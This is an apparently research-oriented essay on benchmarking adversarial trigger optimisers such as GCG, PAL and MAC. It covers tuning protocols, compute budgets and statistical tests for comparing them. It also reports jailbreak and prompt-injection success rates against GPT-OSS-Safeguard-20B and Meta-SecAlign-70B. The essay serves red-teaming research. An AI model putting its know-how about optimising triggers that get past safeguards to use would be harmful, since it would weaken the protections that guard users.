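A paper's best baseline can change a lot without any new method appearing. The abstracts of the March 2026 version of *Claudini* and a later version report the same two tests with quite different baselines. The tests are the attack on GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B and a prompt-injection attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama trained to ignore instructions hidden in untrusted text.

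| Test | Version | Best existing method | Best agent-designed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | March 2026 | At most 10% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Later | 47.5% | 80% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | March 2026 | 56% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | Later | 82% | 100% |

Neither abstract explains the increases. For Meta-SecAlign, tuning probably accounts for at least some of the change, because the later abstract describes its 82% baseline as tuned with Optuna, while the earlier one doesn't specify whether its 56% baseline was tuned. The agent-designed methods reached 100% both times, so their scores can't show whether the test became easier.

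On GPT-OSS-Safeguard, something other than baseline tuning must have changed between versions. In the later version, the agent-designed method v53 has an ASR of 75% in the main results but 40% in an appendix. The 40% looks like a leftover from the earlier version. Tuning the baselines can't affect v53, so if both figures refer to the same algorithm and settings, the evaluation must have changed, perhaps through more compute per attack, a longer trigger or different queries. The existing methods in the later results also appear under their plain names, with no sign that Optuna had tuned them.

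The agent-designed methods still lead in the later version, but by less in relative terms. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard, their success rate was at least four times the best baseline's in the earlier version and 1.7 times in the later one. On Meta-SecAlign, their lead shrank from 44 percentage points to 18. Citations of these results should name the version, and anyone who revises a benchmark should rerun one unchanged method under the old and new conditions to show how much the change in evaluation alone moved the scores.

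*Claudini* sensibly concludes from its tuning results that researchers who propose a new attack should compare it with tuned baselines or put it through the same tuning as the other methods.

### A tuning protocol

A fair protocol gives every optimiser the same opportunity to find good settings, and records enough for a reader to check that it did.

Before running any trials, the researchers should publish which settings they will vary, over what range, and on what scale. Each range should extend on both sides of the default. The defaults below come from Ben-Tov and Sharif's jailbreak benchmark, and the ranges are suggestions.

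| Optimiser | Defaults | Suggested range |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 candidates; 256 shortlisted tokens per position | 32 to 1,024; 16 to 1,024 |
| MAC | 256 candidates; 256 shortlisted tokens per position; momentum 0.6 | As GCG; momentum 0 to 0.95 |
| GASLITE | 10 averaged gradients; 7 swaps per step; 256 candidates per swap | 1 to 32; 1 to 15; 32 to 1,024 |
| GBDA | Learning rate 0.3; 10 samples per gradient | 0.003 to 30; 1 to 32 |
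| PEZ | Learning rate 0.1; weight decay 0.1 | 0.001 to 10; 0 to 1 |
| Random search | 128 candidates; first block of 4 tokens; restart after 50 steps without progress | 32 to 1,024; 1 to 10; 10 to 500 |
| BEAST | 15 partial triggers; 15 extensions of each | 5 to 110 for both |

The search should sample learning rates and numbers of candidates on a logarithmic scale, so that it tries values between 0.01 and 0.1 as often as values between 0.1 and 1. If the best setting lies at the edge of its range, the range was probably too narrow.

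**Every optimiser should get the same tuning budget on each model**, measured in both trials and FLOPs. An optimiser with four settings is harder to tune in 100 trials than one with two, but its users would face the same difficulty, so it shouldn't get extra trials. Inventors of a new method should count the versions they tried during development, or at least say so if they have no record.

**Tuning and evaluation should use three separate sets of targets.** The first is for running trials, the second for choosing among the best few settings and the defaults, and the third for the published scores. Nobody should look at the third set until the settings are final. Each set contains instructions for a jailbreak benchmark, or topics with their queries for corpus poisoning.

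**Tuning should use the measure that the benchmark will report.** If the benchmark compares optimisers by their lowest loss after retokenisation, each tuning trial should be scored on that loss. If it measures universality, each trial should score the trigger on inputs it was not optimised on. In the GPT-OSS-Safeguard test, the existing methods were weak on held-out queries, so tuning them for still lower training loss would not have helped.

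Comparisons should report default and tuned scores side by side for each model. Default scores show what readers will get if they run the method with its default settings, while tuned scores are a better guide to what the algorithm can do. A large difference between the two means the method needs careful setup.

It also helps to publish the score of every trial. If the researchers drew settings at random, readers can then work out how well an optimiser would do with less tuning. With $n$ trials sorted from lowest loss $\ell_{(1)}$ to highest $\ell_{(n)}$, the expected best loss from $k$ randomly chosen trials is

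$$\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1} \ell_{(i)} \, \frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that trial $i$ is the best of the $k$. Suppose optimiser A has losses of 1, 2, 4 and 5 in four trials, and optimiser B has 2, 2, 2 and 3. With one random trial, the expected loss is 3.00 for A and 2.25 for B. With the best of two, it is 1.83 for A and 2.00 for B. B is therefore better without tuning, but A is better with two or more trials. The formula does not work for Optuna's trials, because Bayesian search uses earlier trials to choose later ones.

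### What tuning costs

Tuning 14 optimisers on four models, with 100 trials on five tasks each and $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOPs per run, would cost up to

$$14 \times 4 \times 100 \times 5 \times (3 \times 10^{17}) = 8.4 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOPs}$$

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran 14 optimisers on 180 tasks in their jailbreak benchmark, using at most $7.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. Full tuning would take about eleven times as much compute. In their timing test, a GCG run about as large as each tuning run took an hour on one GPU. At that speed, the 28,000 tuning runs would take more than three years on one GPU, or 12 days on a hundred.

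*Claudini* used less compute because it tuned on one model with a smaller cap. If each trial ran on the same five training targets as the AI agent's experiments, its 2,500 trials used about $1.25 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs.

Running **fewer trials** is the easiest way to save compute. If each trial draws its settings at random from the search space, the chance that at least one of $n$ trials lands in the best 5% is $1 - 0.95^n$. This is 99% for 100 trials, 95% for 60, 64% for 20 and 40% for 10. The chance doesn't depend on how many settings are tuned, but if their ranges are badly chosen, even the best 5% can be mediocre. Cutting from 100 trials to 20 would save four fifths of the compute, but about a third of the optimisers would miss the best 5%, so the ranking would depend more on luck.

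**Staged tuning** drops weak settings early. For example, a benchmark could run 100 settings at a tenth of the compute cap, continue with the best 25 to a third of the cap, then run the best four and the defaults at the full cap on five new targets. With five targets in each stage, this takes the compute of up to 117 full runs, compared with 500 for full tuning. In the jailbreak benchmark, the rankings of optimisers at a tenth and a third of the cap agreed well with the final ranking. This is encouraging, but each optimiser's settings were fixed. The best settings in a short run may still not be the best in a full run, because the best number of candidates probably depends on how many steps the search will take. Keeping 25 settings after the first stage reduces the risk of dropping a good one.

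Tuning on one model instead of all four takes a quarter of the compute, but the settings can transfer badly, as ADC's did in *Claudini*. Running both the defaults and the transferred settings on five tuning tasks for each of the other three models, and keeping whichever does better, helps avoid this. If *Claudini* had used the better of the two sets for each model, ADC's average loss would have been about 3.79, compared with 4.47 for the defaults and 6.03 for the Qwen settings. That estimate is slightly optimistic because it uses the held-out scores themselves to choose between the sets.

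| Plan for 14 optimisers and four models | Equivalent number of full runs | FLOPs | Cost relative to the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tuning on every model | 28,000 | $8.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 11.1 |
| Full tuning on one model, with the check on three | 7,420 | $2.2 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.9 |
| Staged tuning on every model | 6,530 | $2.0 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.6 |
| 20 trials on every model | 5,600 | $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 2.2 |
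| Staged tuning on one model, with the check on three | 2,050 | $6.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 0.8 |

The last plan takes less compute than the benchmark itself, so it is a reasonable minimum. It protects each optimiser from settings that fail badly on a new model, but it can't find settings that work only on that model. A group with more compute should use it for staged tuning on every model, starting with the optimisers that have a learning rate.

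Tuning only the leading optimisers takes even less compute but is harder to defend. SM-GCG ranked last of the 12 before tuning and eighth afterwards, so a benchmark that tuned only the top half would have left it last. A paper with one new method need only compare it with GCG and the two or three strongest published optimisers, with the same tuning budget for all of them.

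## Testing whether a difference is real

Two optimisers will almost never finish with exactly the same average loss, even if neither is better. The outcome of a single run depends on four things besides the optimiser:

- **Seed.** The random seed sets the starting trigger and the candidates drawn at each step.
- **Instruction.** Models resist some requests more than others.
- **Target string.** Some target responses are harder to force than others. If each instruction has only one target response, nobody can separate this effect from the instruction's.
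- **Model.** With default settings in *Claudini*, I-GCG-LSGM and TAO have almost equal average losses over five models. TAO does better on both Gemma models, and I-GCG-LSGM does better on the other three.

A statistical test estimates how often variation of this kind would produce a gap as large as the observed one.

### Pairing the runs

Every optimiser should face the same tasks, where a task is one combination of model, instruction and seed. Hard instructions tend to be hard for every optimiser, so comparing two optimisers within each task removes much of that variation. If their losses have standard deviations $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ across tasks and a correlation of $r$, the difference between them has variance

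$$\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\sigma_A\sigma_B$$

Suppose both standard deviations are 0.4, the correlation is 0.8, and each optimiser runs on 45 independent tasks. The 95% interval for the average difference is about ±0.07 if the optimisers share the same tasks and ±0.17 if they use separate ones. Separate tasks would need five times as many runs to reach the same precision. With 45 tasks each, a comparison would usually detect a true gap of 0.1 if the tasks were shared and miss it if they were separate.

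Using the same seeds for two optimisers helps less than using the same instructions, because the optimisers can start from the same trigger but soon use their random numbers differently. Sharing seeds still takes no extra effort.

### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Ben-Tov and Sharif follow a procedure from Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*. It starts from the mean ranks of $k$ optimisers over $N$ tasks. If all the optimisers were equivalent, every mean rank $R_j$ would be close to $(k+1)/2$, which is 7.5 for 14 optimisers. The Friedman test measures how far the mean ranks depart from that:

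$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left[\sum_j R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right]$$

Ben-Tov and Sharif report a test statistic of 1,468 for the 14 optimisers and 180 tasks in their jailbreak benchmark. If the optimisers were equivalent, the statistic would exceed 22.4 only 5% of the time. Its maximum is 2,340, reached if the optimisers ranked in the same order on every task. The optimisers clearly differ, which is unsurprising in a set that includes plain HotFlip, but the test doesn't identify which ones differ.

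The Nemenyi test compares every pair. It calls two optimisers different if their mean ranks are at least one *critical difference* apart:

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

The constant $q$ grows with the number of optimisers, because 14 of them make 91 pairs and each pair is another chance of a false alarm. Demšar's table stops at ten optimisers. For 14, at the usual 5% level, $q$ is about 3.35, so

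$$\text{CD} = 3.35\sqrt{\frac{14 \times 15}{6 \times 180}} \approx 1.48$$

PAL's mean rank is about 3, MAC's about 3.5 and GCG's about 4.5. PAL beats GCG because the gap of about 1.5 between them barely exceeds the critical difference. MAC does not differ significantly from either. Calling PAL and MAC "tied" means only that this test found no difference between them, which doesn't show that they perform equally well. In a similar case, Demšar concludes that the data are insufficient to place the middle method in either group.

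The test code needs checking too. *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"* (2017) reports that a reader noticed one method had higher scores than another on all three products in a dataset but a lower rank score. The researchers traced the problem to their implementation of the Nemenyi test. Working out the critical difference by hand, as above, takes a minute and catches some of these errors.

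### Repeated instructions

The formula treats the 180 tasks as independent, but they reuse the same 15 instructions on four models with three seeds each. If PAL suits one instruction on Llama, it will probably beat GCG with all three seeds. Those three wins are weaker evidence than wins on three different instructions. Demšar defines the sample size as the number of datasets, however many times researchers sample from each. He allows repeated results to count separately only if they are independent.

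A stricter count, which includes each pair of model and instruction only once, gives $N = 60$ and a critical difference of 2.56, well above the gap between PAL and GCG. Ben-Tov and Sharif do not report this calculation.

That count is too strict if the seeds provide some independent information. If the rank differences from two seeds on the same pair have a correlation of $r$, the 180 tasks are equivalent to about $180/(1+2r)$ independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 gives 90 tasks and a critical difference of 2.09. A gap of 1.5 needs 175 independent tasks to be significant, so even a correlation of 0.02 would make it non-significant.

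PAL may still be better than GCG. Averaging the losses over seeds before ranking would also change the ranks. With less noise, the better optimiser would win more consistently, and the gap could grow. The results Ben-Tov and Sharif released would show whether it does.

The right count also depends on the claim. If the claim covers only these 60 pairs of model and instruction, chance comes mainly from the seeds, and counting all 180 tasks is reasonable. A claim about harmful instructions in general has only 15 independent units, the instructions themselves, so the critical difference is 5.1. The Friedman result would still be significant, because 15 tasks with the same level of agreement would give a value of about 122, far above the threshold of 22.4.

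### What mean ranks leave out

Mean ranks ignore the size of each difference, so an optimiser can have a better mean rank than another but a much worse average loss. Suppose optimiser A's loss is 0.01 lower than B's on 100 tasks and 1.0 higher on the other 80. A has the better mean rank, but B's average loss is 0.44 lower. Demšar accepts this because a few extreme results can't dominate a rank-based test, and the test doesn't require scores from different datasets to be on the same scale.

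Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, argue against the Nemenyi test because mean ranks depend on which other methods are in the comparison. They show how a researcher could inflate a new method's lead by adding weaker variants of it. Suppose a new optimiser and an older rival each win 50 of 100 tasks, and the researcher adds three variants that always place just behind the new one. The rival finishes one place ahead when it wins but four places behind when it loses, because the variants also beat it. The new optimiser's mean rank is therefore 1.5 better. With five methods and 100 tasks, the critical difference is only 0.61, so the test reports a significant difference between two methods that beat each other equally often.

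This can happen with real data too. Benavoli and colleagues compared two versions of naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on 54 datasets. They repeated the test with each of ten possible pairs of other classifiers included. The test found a significant difference between the two versions with seven of the pairs and none with the other three, although the two versions' scores were the same each time.

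The mean-rank test can also miss a real difference, an error at least as relevant to trigger optimisers. Benavoli and colleagues ran a simulation on 20 datasets with two methods that really differed and three others whose performance was far from both. A sign test, which counts only the wins between the two methods, detected the difference 94% of the time, compared with 4.6% for the mean-rank test.

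The same thing could happen in the jailbreak benchmark. If one optimiser came first and another second on all 180 tasks, their mean ranks would differ by 1. That is less than the critical difference of 1.48, so the difference would not be significant under the Nemenyi test.

When Ben-Tov and Sharif added McPAL, a combination of MAC and PAL, to their embedding benchmark of 96 tasks, PAL's mean rank went from 2.31 to 2.94 and MAC's from 2.48 to 3.16. Adding an optimiser moves another down one place on each task where the new one does better, so if the earlier runs stayed the same, McPAL beat PAL on about 63% of tasks and MAC on about 68%. The Nemenyi test shows no significant difference among the three. Both of McPAL's leads would be significant in sign tests that treated the 96 tasks as independent, before any correction for multiple comparisons.

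### Paired tests with a correction

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of methods using only that pair's results, with either the sign test or the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For jailbreaks, this means first averaging each optimiser's losses over seeds, so that each instruction counts once per model.

The sign test checks whether one optimiser wins more often than expected by chance. With 15 instructions, it needs at least 12 wins for significance at the 5% level. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their direction, with the smallest ranked 1. It then adds up the ranks of the wins and losses separately and checks whether the smaller total is unusually small. It detects more real differences than the sign test because large wins count for more, but it assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically. It is best to run it separately on each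 model to avoid mixing different loss scales.

Many comparisons require a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of comparisons. If 13 optimisers are each compared with GCG on 15 instructions, a sign test then requires 14 wins out of 15. Holm's method is less strict but still limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

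Demšar tests three tuned versions of a decision-tree algorithm against the original and gets p-values of 0.016, 0.019 and 0.607. The Bonferroni correction uses a threshold of 0.017 for all three, so only the first difference is significant. Holm's method compares the p-values, from smallest to largest, with thresholds of 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two differences are significant.

Researchers should also test only the comparisons they care about. If the question is whether each optimiser beats GCG, there are 13 comparisons instead of 91, and the difference in mean rank needed for significance on 180 independent tasks falls from 1.48 to about 1.27. *An Extension on "Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets"* (García and Herrera, 2008) proposes more powerful procedures than Nemenyi's for comparing every pair.

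### Bootstrap and hierarchical models

A p-value doesn't tell the reader how large a difference is. A **bootstrap by instruction** gives an interval for it and handles the repeated runs:

1. Draw 15 instructions at random from the original 15, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep all the runs for each drawn instruction, across every model, seed and optimiser.
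3. Calculate the average difference in loss between the two optimisers.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling the 180 tasks individually would again treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. Resampling by instruction still tends to make it slightly too narrow, because there are only 15 instructions. The same procedure works for ASR and can show how often each optimiser comes first.

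A **hierarchical model** estimates how much each source of variation contributes. For two optimisers, the difference in loss on model $m$, instruction $i$ and seed $s$ is

$$d_{mis} = \mu + a_m + b_i + c_{mi} + e_{mis}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall difference, and the other terms are the effects of the model, the instruction, their combination and the seed. With $M$ models, $I$ instructions and $S$ seeds, the estimate of $\mu$ has variance

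$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{I} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{MI} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MIS}$$

Extra seeds reduce only the last term. Four models are also too few to estimate $\sigma_a$ well. Reporting each model separately is safer than making a claim about language models in general.

### High correlations with a different winner

Researchers often use Spearman's correlation to argue that a ranking holds under other conditions. For example, Ben-Tov and Sharif report 0.94 between their jailbreak and embedding rankings. A correlation this high is possible even when two rankings completely disagree about the best methods. In this invented example, two benchmarks rank the same 14 optimisers.

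| Optimiser | Place in benchmark 1 | Place in benchmark 2 | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| The other nine | 6 to 14 | The same | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 40, so the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 40}{14 \times 195} \approx 0.91$$

The rank correlation among the best five optimisers is −1, because their order is exactly reversed. The nine weaker optimisers produce nearly all of the agreement, but someone choosing an optimiser cares little whether ninth and tenth place are stable.

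Calculating the correlation for only the best five optimisers helps a little. Random orderings of five items have a correlation of 0.9 or more about 4% of the time, so a lower correlation is weak evidence of agreement. It is more useful to list the best optimisers under each condition, with an interval for the difference between each pair.

### How many tasks to run

For a fixed number of runs, more instructions are usually better than more seeds. Suppose the difference between two optimisers on one model has a standard deviation of 0.4 between instructions and 0.6 between seeds.

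| Instructions | Seeds per instruction | Runs per optimiser | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 45 | 0.14 |
| 45 | 1 | 45 | 0.11 |
| 15 | 30 | 450 | 0.11 |

Matching the precision of 45 instructions with one seed each takes ten times as many runs if only 15 instructions are used. ClearHarm contains at least 115 instructions, so Ben-Tov and Sharif could have used 45 per model without extra compute. A few instructions should still be run with several seeds to measure how much of the variation comes from the seed.

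Demšar's rule of thumb of more than ten datasets and more than five algorithms only ensures that the Friedman test's approximation is accurate. Detecting a difference can take far more. The next table shows roughly how many instructions a sign test needs for an 80% chance of detecting a better optimiser, with each instruction counted once.

| Share of instructions on which the new optimiser is better | One planned comparison | 13 comparisons, with Bonferroni correction |
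|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 350 |
| 70% | 50 | 90 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 |

With 15 instructions, a sign test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the new optimiser is better on about 85% of them, even in a single planned comparison. A Wilcoxon test usually needs fewer instructions if the differences are roughly symmetric.

Researchers should decide on the smallest difference that matters to them, run a pilot to estimate the variation, and use both to set the number of instructions before the main runs. Adding instructions until a difference becomes significant raises the false-alarm rate well above the stated 5%.

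## What controlled comparisons on language models have found

An early large comparison, *HarmBench* (2024), tested 18 attack methods, including GCG, AutoPrompt, PEZ and GBDA, on 33 models. No method worked well on every model, but GCG was the most effective on robust ones such as Llama 2, where its ASR was 31.8% on the 7B chat model and 30.2% on the 13B one. *HarmBench* used the same requests, response length and judge for every method, but it compared complete attacks, so its results don't isolate the effect of the search.

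*HarmBench* also trained a model to resist triggers that GCG kept updating during training, and GCG's ASR on that model was only 5.9%. The training protected less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a language model writes the prompts. Ranking optimisers on this model alone would make GCG look weaker than it is elsewhere, so a benchmark should avoid targets hardened against one of the optimisers being compared.

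Boreiko and colleagues compared five attacks using the FLOP accounting that both large benchmarks later adopted. They also limited how unusual a prompt could look, with a filter that estimates how common the prompt's short word sequences are, and adapted the attacks to this filter. The two later benchmarks set no such limit, so optimisers could produce gibberish.

*Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (Williams, 2024) is the first head-to-head comparison of recent discrete optimisers on a different task, recovering the prompt behind a generated image. The optimisers searched for text whose embedding matched the image's under CLIP, a model that embeds text and images in the same space. They were good at minimising the mismatch between the two embeddings, but an ordinary captioning model often produced prompts whose images looked more like the original. The mismatch was therefore a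 poor proxy for how closely a prompt's image would resemble the original.

### The jailbreak ranking

Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked 14 optimisers by the lowest loss each reached on harmful instructions, with equal compute caps and mostly published settings.

| Place | Optimisers | Mean rank out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PAL | About 3 |
| 2 | MAC | About 3.5 |
| 3 | GCG | About 4.5 |
| 4 to 9 | RAL, ARCA, AutoPrompt, GASLITE, QCG, random search | About 5 for RAL, the best black-box method |
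| 10 to 13 | GBDA, PEZ, BEAST, AdvDecoding | Behind all of the above |
| 14 | HotFlip | Significantly worse than every other optimiser |

HotFlip's last place is unsurprising, because the method relies on the gradient's estimate and never measures a candidate's loss. The bottom five also include both continuous-relaxation methods and both beam-search methods, although beam search stops with most of its compute budget unused.

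More surprisingly, RAL performed about as well as GCG even though it replaces the gradient with random numbers. This suggests that, at GCG's default settings, a gradient-free search can make up for most of what the gradient provides by taking more steps. The gradient still seems useful, since PAL, which is RAL with a gradient and more candidates per step, finished about two places ahead.

Ben-Tov and Sharif then combined the two leaders, PAL and MAC, into a new optimiser, McPAL, which uses PAL's 128 candidates per step and MAC's gradient momentum. On the jailbreak benchmark, McPAL had the best mean rank at 3.26, ahead of PAL at 3.49 and MAC at 4.03. With 15 optimisers the critical difference is 1.60, so the three are statistically tied.

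Adding McPAL to the ranking moved PAL and MAC down by about half a place each. If the earlier runs stayed the same, McPAL beat each of them on roughly half the tasks, which is close to what chance would give between equally good methods. The comparison also slightly favours McPAL, because Ben-Tov and Sharif designed it after seeing which optimisers led this benchmark, then tested it on the same tasks. They keep the benchmark open as an online leaderboard, so later submissions may change the order.

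### The random-target ranking

*Claudini* tested a wider set of existing methods on random targets. The table gives average losses on held-out targets for 17 of its 33 entries, all at default settings. The lowest loss in each column is in bold and is also the lowest of all 33.

| Place | Method | Average | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
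| 1 | I-GCG-LSGM | **3.23** | 4.05 | **3.41** | 4.38 | 2.15 | **2.15** |
| 2 | TAO | 3.26 | 5.16 | 3.84 | **2.93** | 1.51 | 2.88 |
| 3 | I-GCG | 3.43 | **4.04** | 3.69 | 4.89 | 2.05 | 2.44 |
| 4 | AttnGCG | 3.76 | 6.11 | 3.96 | 3.59 | 1.76 | 3.37 |
| 5 | MAC | 3.85 | 6.18 | 3.42 | 4.54 | 1.94 | 3.17 |
| 6 | MC-GCG | 3.88 | 6.58 | 3.56 | 4.23 | 1.87 | 3.17 |
| 7 | Probe Sampling | 4.10 | 6.68 | 4.12 | 4.82 | 1.92 | 2.96 |
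| 8 | GCG | 4.43 | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 |
| 9 | PGD | 4.44 | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 |
| 10 | ADC | 4.47 | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | **0.27** | 2.57 |
| 17 | GCG++ | 6.83 | 10.12 | 6.04 | 7.78 | 2.54 | 7.65 |
| 18 | ARCA | 7.11 | 12.26 | 9.51 | 3.75 | 1.28 | 8.72 |
| 20 | AutoPrompt | 9.24 | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 |
| 24 | GBDA | 11.01 | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 |
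| 25 | PEZ | 11.21 | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 |
| 27 | Random search | 12.33 | 12.03 | 9.82 | 17.45 | 12.74 | 9.62 |
| 29 | BEAST | 13.58 | 12.74 | 11.34 | 17.98 | 14.91 | 10.94 |

These losses appear to be averages per target token. A model that guessed uniformly over its vocabulary would have a loss of about 10 to 12.5 per token, depending on vocabulary size. Random search and BEAST ended with losses about that high or higher. Even I-GCG-LSGM's 3.23 corresponds to a typical probability of only 4% for each target token. Most of these methods did not come close to forcing the target, so the benchmark mostly ranks partial progress.

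All seven methods ahead of GCG are variants of it. I-GCG-LSGM and MAC change the gradient before GCG uses it to shortlist tokens. TAO favours token swaps that move the embedding in the direction the gradient indicates. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which introduced the method, combines this search with a loss that first suppresses refusals and later penalises replies that only look harmful. *Claudini* removed that loss, so TAO's second place reflects only how it chooses swaps. Probe Sampling uses a small model to screen candidates before the target model evaluates them.

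The optimisers' ranking depends heavily on the model. ADC has by far the lowest loss on Gemma-2-2B and ranks third on Llama-3-8B, but it ranks 15th on Qwen and 17th on Llama-2. ARCA ranks second on Gemma-2-2B, third on Gemma-7B and 27th on Qwen. I-GCG-LSGM has the best average but ranks 13th on Gemma-2-2B, where plain GCG beats it.

One difficult model can also dominate the averages. Two GCG variants outside the table, Mask-GCG and SM-GCG, have losses above 12 on Gemma-7B, which puts them 14th and 15th overall. On the other four models they average 3.94 and 3.98, both better than GCG's 4.28.

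The winner also depends on how the results are summarised. I-GCG-LSGM wins on average loss by 0.03, a gap far too small to matter. TAO wins when all 33 entries are ranked on each model and their places are averaged, with 3.8 against 4.6 for I-GCG-LSGM.

The best agent-designed methods, v53 and v82, both average 1.85. Part of their advantage could come from having been developed on three of the five models, but they also beat I-GCG-LSGM on the two that the agent never used. On Gemma-2-2B, the loss is 0.67 for v53, 1.41 for v82 and 2.15 for I-GCG-LSGM. On Llama-3-8B, the losses are 0.40, 0.77 and 2.15, respectively.

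### Where the rankings agree

The two benchmarks share eight methods: MAC, GCG, ARCA, AutoPrompt, GBDA, PEZ, random search and BEAST. Among them, MAC ranks first and GCG second in both benchmarks. ARCA and AutoPrompt follow at some distance on random targets and also rank behind GCG on jailbreaks. GBDA, PEZ and BEAST do badly in both. Random search is the only method whose relative ranking clearly differs between the two, as it beats GBDA and PEZ on jailbreaks but trails them on random targets.

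MAC's advantage over GCG is modest. It ranks about one place higher on jailbreaks, which is not a statistically significant difference, and has the lower loss on four of the five models on random targets. MAC was still ahead on average after tuning. The consistency of these results is more persuasive than any one of them, but it doesn't prove that momentum is responsible, because in the jailbreak benchmark MAC also uses half as many candidates per step as GCG and so takes about twice as many steps.

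Not all continuous relaxation methods do as poorly as GBDA and PEZ. PGD and ADC are also relaxation methods, and their average losses on random targets are nearly the same as GCG's. The agent's v82, a modified version of ADC, beats every existing method. However, COLD-Attack, another relaxation method, comes last of the 33 entries, with an average loss of 17.77. Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test PGD or ADC, so their benchmark doesn't show whether either would do well on jailbreaks.

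### PAL and GCG++

The jailbreak and random-target benchmarks give seemingly contradictory rankings to methods from *PAL* (Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues, 2024). PAL leads the jailbreak benchmark, but GCG++, from the same paper, does worse than GCG on all five models in the random-target benchmark.

They are different algorithms that share some parts. Sitawarin and colleagues designed PAL to attack models behind an API. Each step works as follows:

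1. Compute the gradient on a proxy model and sample 128 candidates, as GCG does.
2. Evaluate all 128 on the proxy and keep the 32 with the lowest loss.
3. Query the target model with those 32 and move to the best one.
4. If desired, fine-tune the proxy on the target's responses to make the two models more alike.

GCG++ is a white-box attack that uses no proxy model. It adds PAL's small implementation changes to GCG, fits the target response to the model's chat format, and replaces cross-entropy with the Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss, which compares each target token's score with the highest score among the other tokens. Ben-Tov and Sharif's toolbox implements PAL and GCG++ separately, and their benchmark includes only PAL.

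Unlike the published attack, the version of PAL in that benchmark is essentially GCG with 128 candidates per step and some changes to how it samples them. Ben-Tov and Sharif used the target model as its own proxy. The filter in step 2 then can't affect the outcome, because the best of the 128 candidates is always among the best 32 by the same loss. The published attack also starts from a trigger that GCG++ has already optimised on the proxy, while the benchmark starts every method from random tokens.

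PAL's lead over GCG may therefore come mostly from its smaller number of candidates, which lets it take more steps for the same compute.

GCG++'s poor result needs a different explanation, possibly its CW loss. *Claudini* doesn't make clear whether its version of GCG++ kept that loss. The paper describes a standard cross-entropy loss for all methods, but lists GCG++ among those that needed no adaptation. If the CW loss remained, GCG++ was optimising a different quantity from the one the benchmark scored.

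The CW loss can improve without the target token becoming more likely. Suppose a random target token has a probability of 0.01% and the most likely token has 80%. The CW loss depends on the gap between their log-probabilities, which is 8.99. A new trigger lowers the most likely token to 8% and spreads the difference over many other tokens, leaving the target at 0.01%. The gap falls to 6.68, but the cross-entropy is still 9.21. On random targets, where the wanted token often starts out very unlikely, a search could lower the CW loss a lot in this way.

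Other differences between the benchmarks explain less:

- **Compute.** The two caps allow GCG a similar number of steps, and PAL also led the jailbreak benchmark at every smaller budget.
- **Trigger length.** The trigger has 20 tokens for jailbreaks and 15 for random targets. Length affects the loss a search can reach. When Ben-Tov and Sharif used GCG to recover an image prompt, the similarity rose from 0.51 with five tokens to 0.63 with twenty. But a slightly shorter trigger affects GCG and GCG++ alike and gives no obvious reason for one to fall behind.
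- **Default settings.** *Claudini* tuned the 25 best methods, which should include GCG++ in 17th place, but GCG++ did not make the final 12. If it differed from GCG only in its number of candidates, tuning should have brought it close to tuned GCG, unless the search ranges were too narrow.
- **Implementation.** Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the fidelity of their GCG, not their PAL, and *Claudini* reports no fidelity test for GCG++. A coding fault could explain part of either result.

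The loss and the implementation are therefore the best explanations for GCG++'s low ranking. *PAL*, the paper that introduced GCG++, reports the opposite order on real jailbreaks of Llama-2-7B. Its introduction gives ASRs of 80% for GCG++ and 56% for GCG, while its abstract gives 94% for GCG++. In those jailbreaks, GCG++ also benefits from a better-fitted target response, an advantage it loses when the target is random.

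One experiment could settle most of this. It would run GCG with 512 candidates, GCG with 128, PAL, GCG++ with cross-entropy and GCG++ with the CW loss, all in one codebase, on both affirmative and random targets. With 15 targets of each type and three seeds, one model would take 450 runs, or about 19 days on one GPU at an hour per run.

### Gradient-free search

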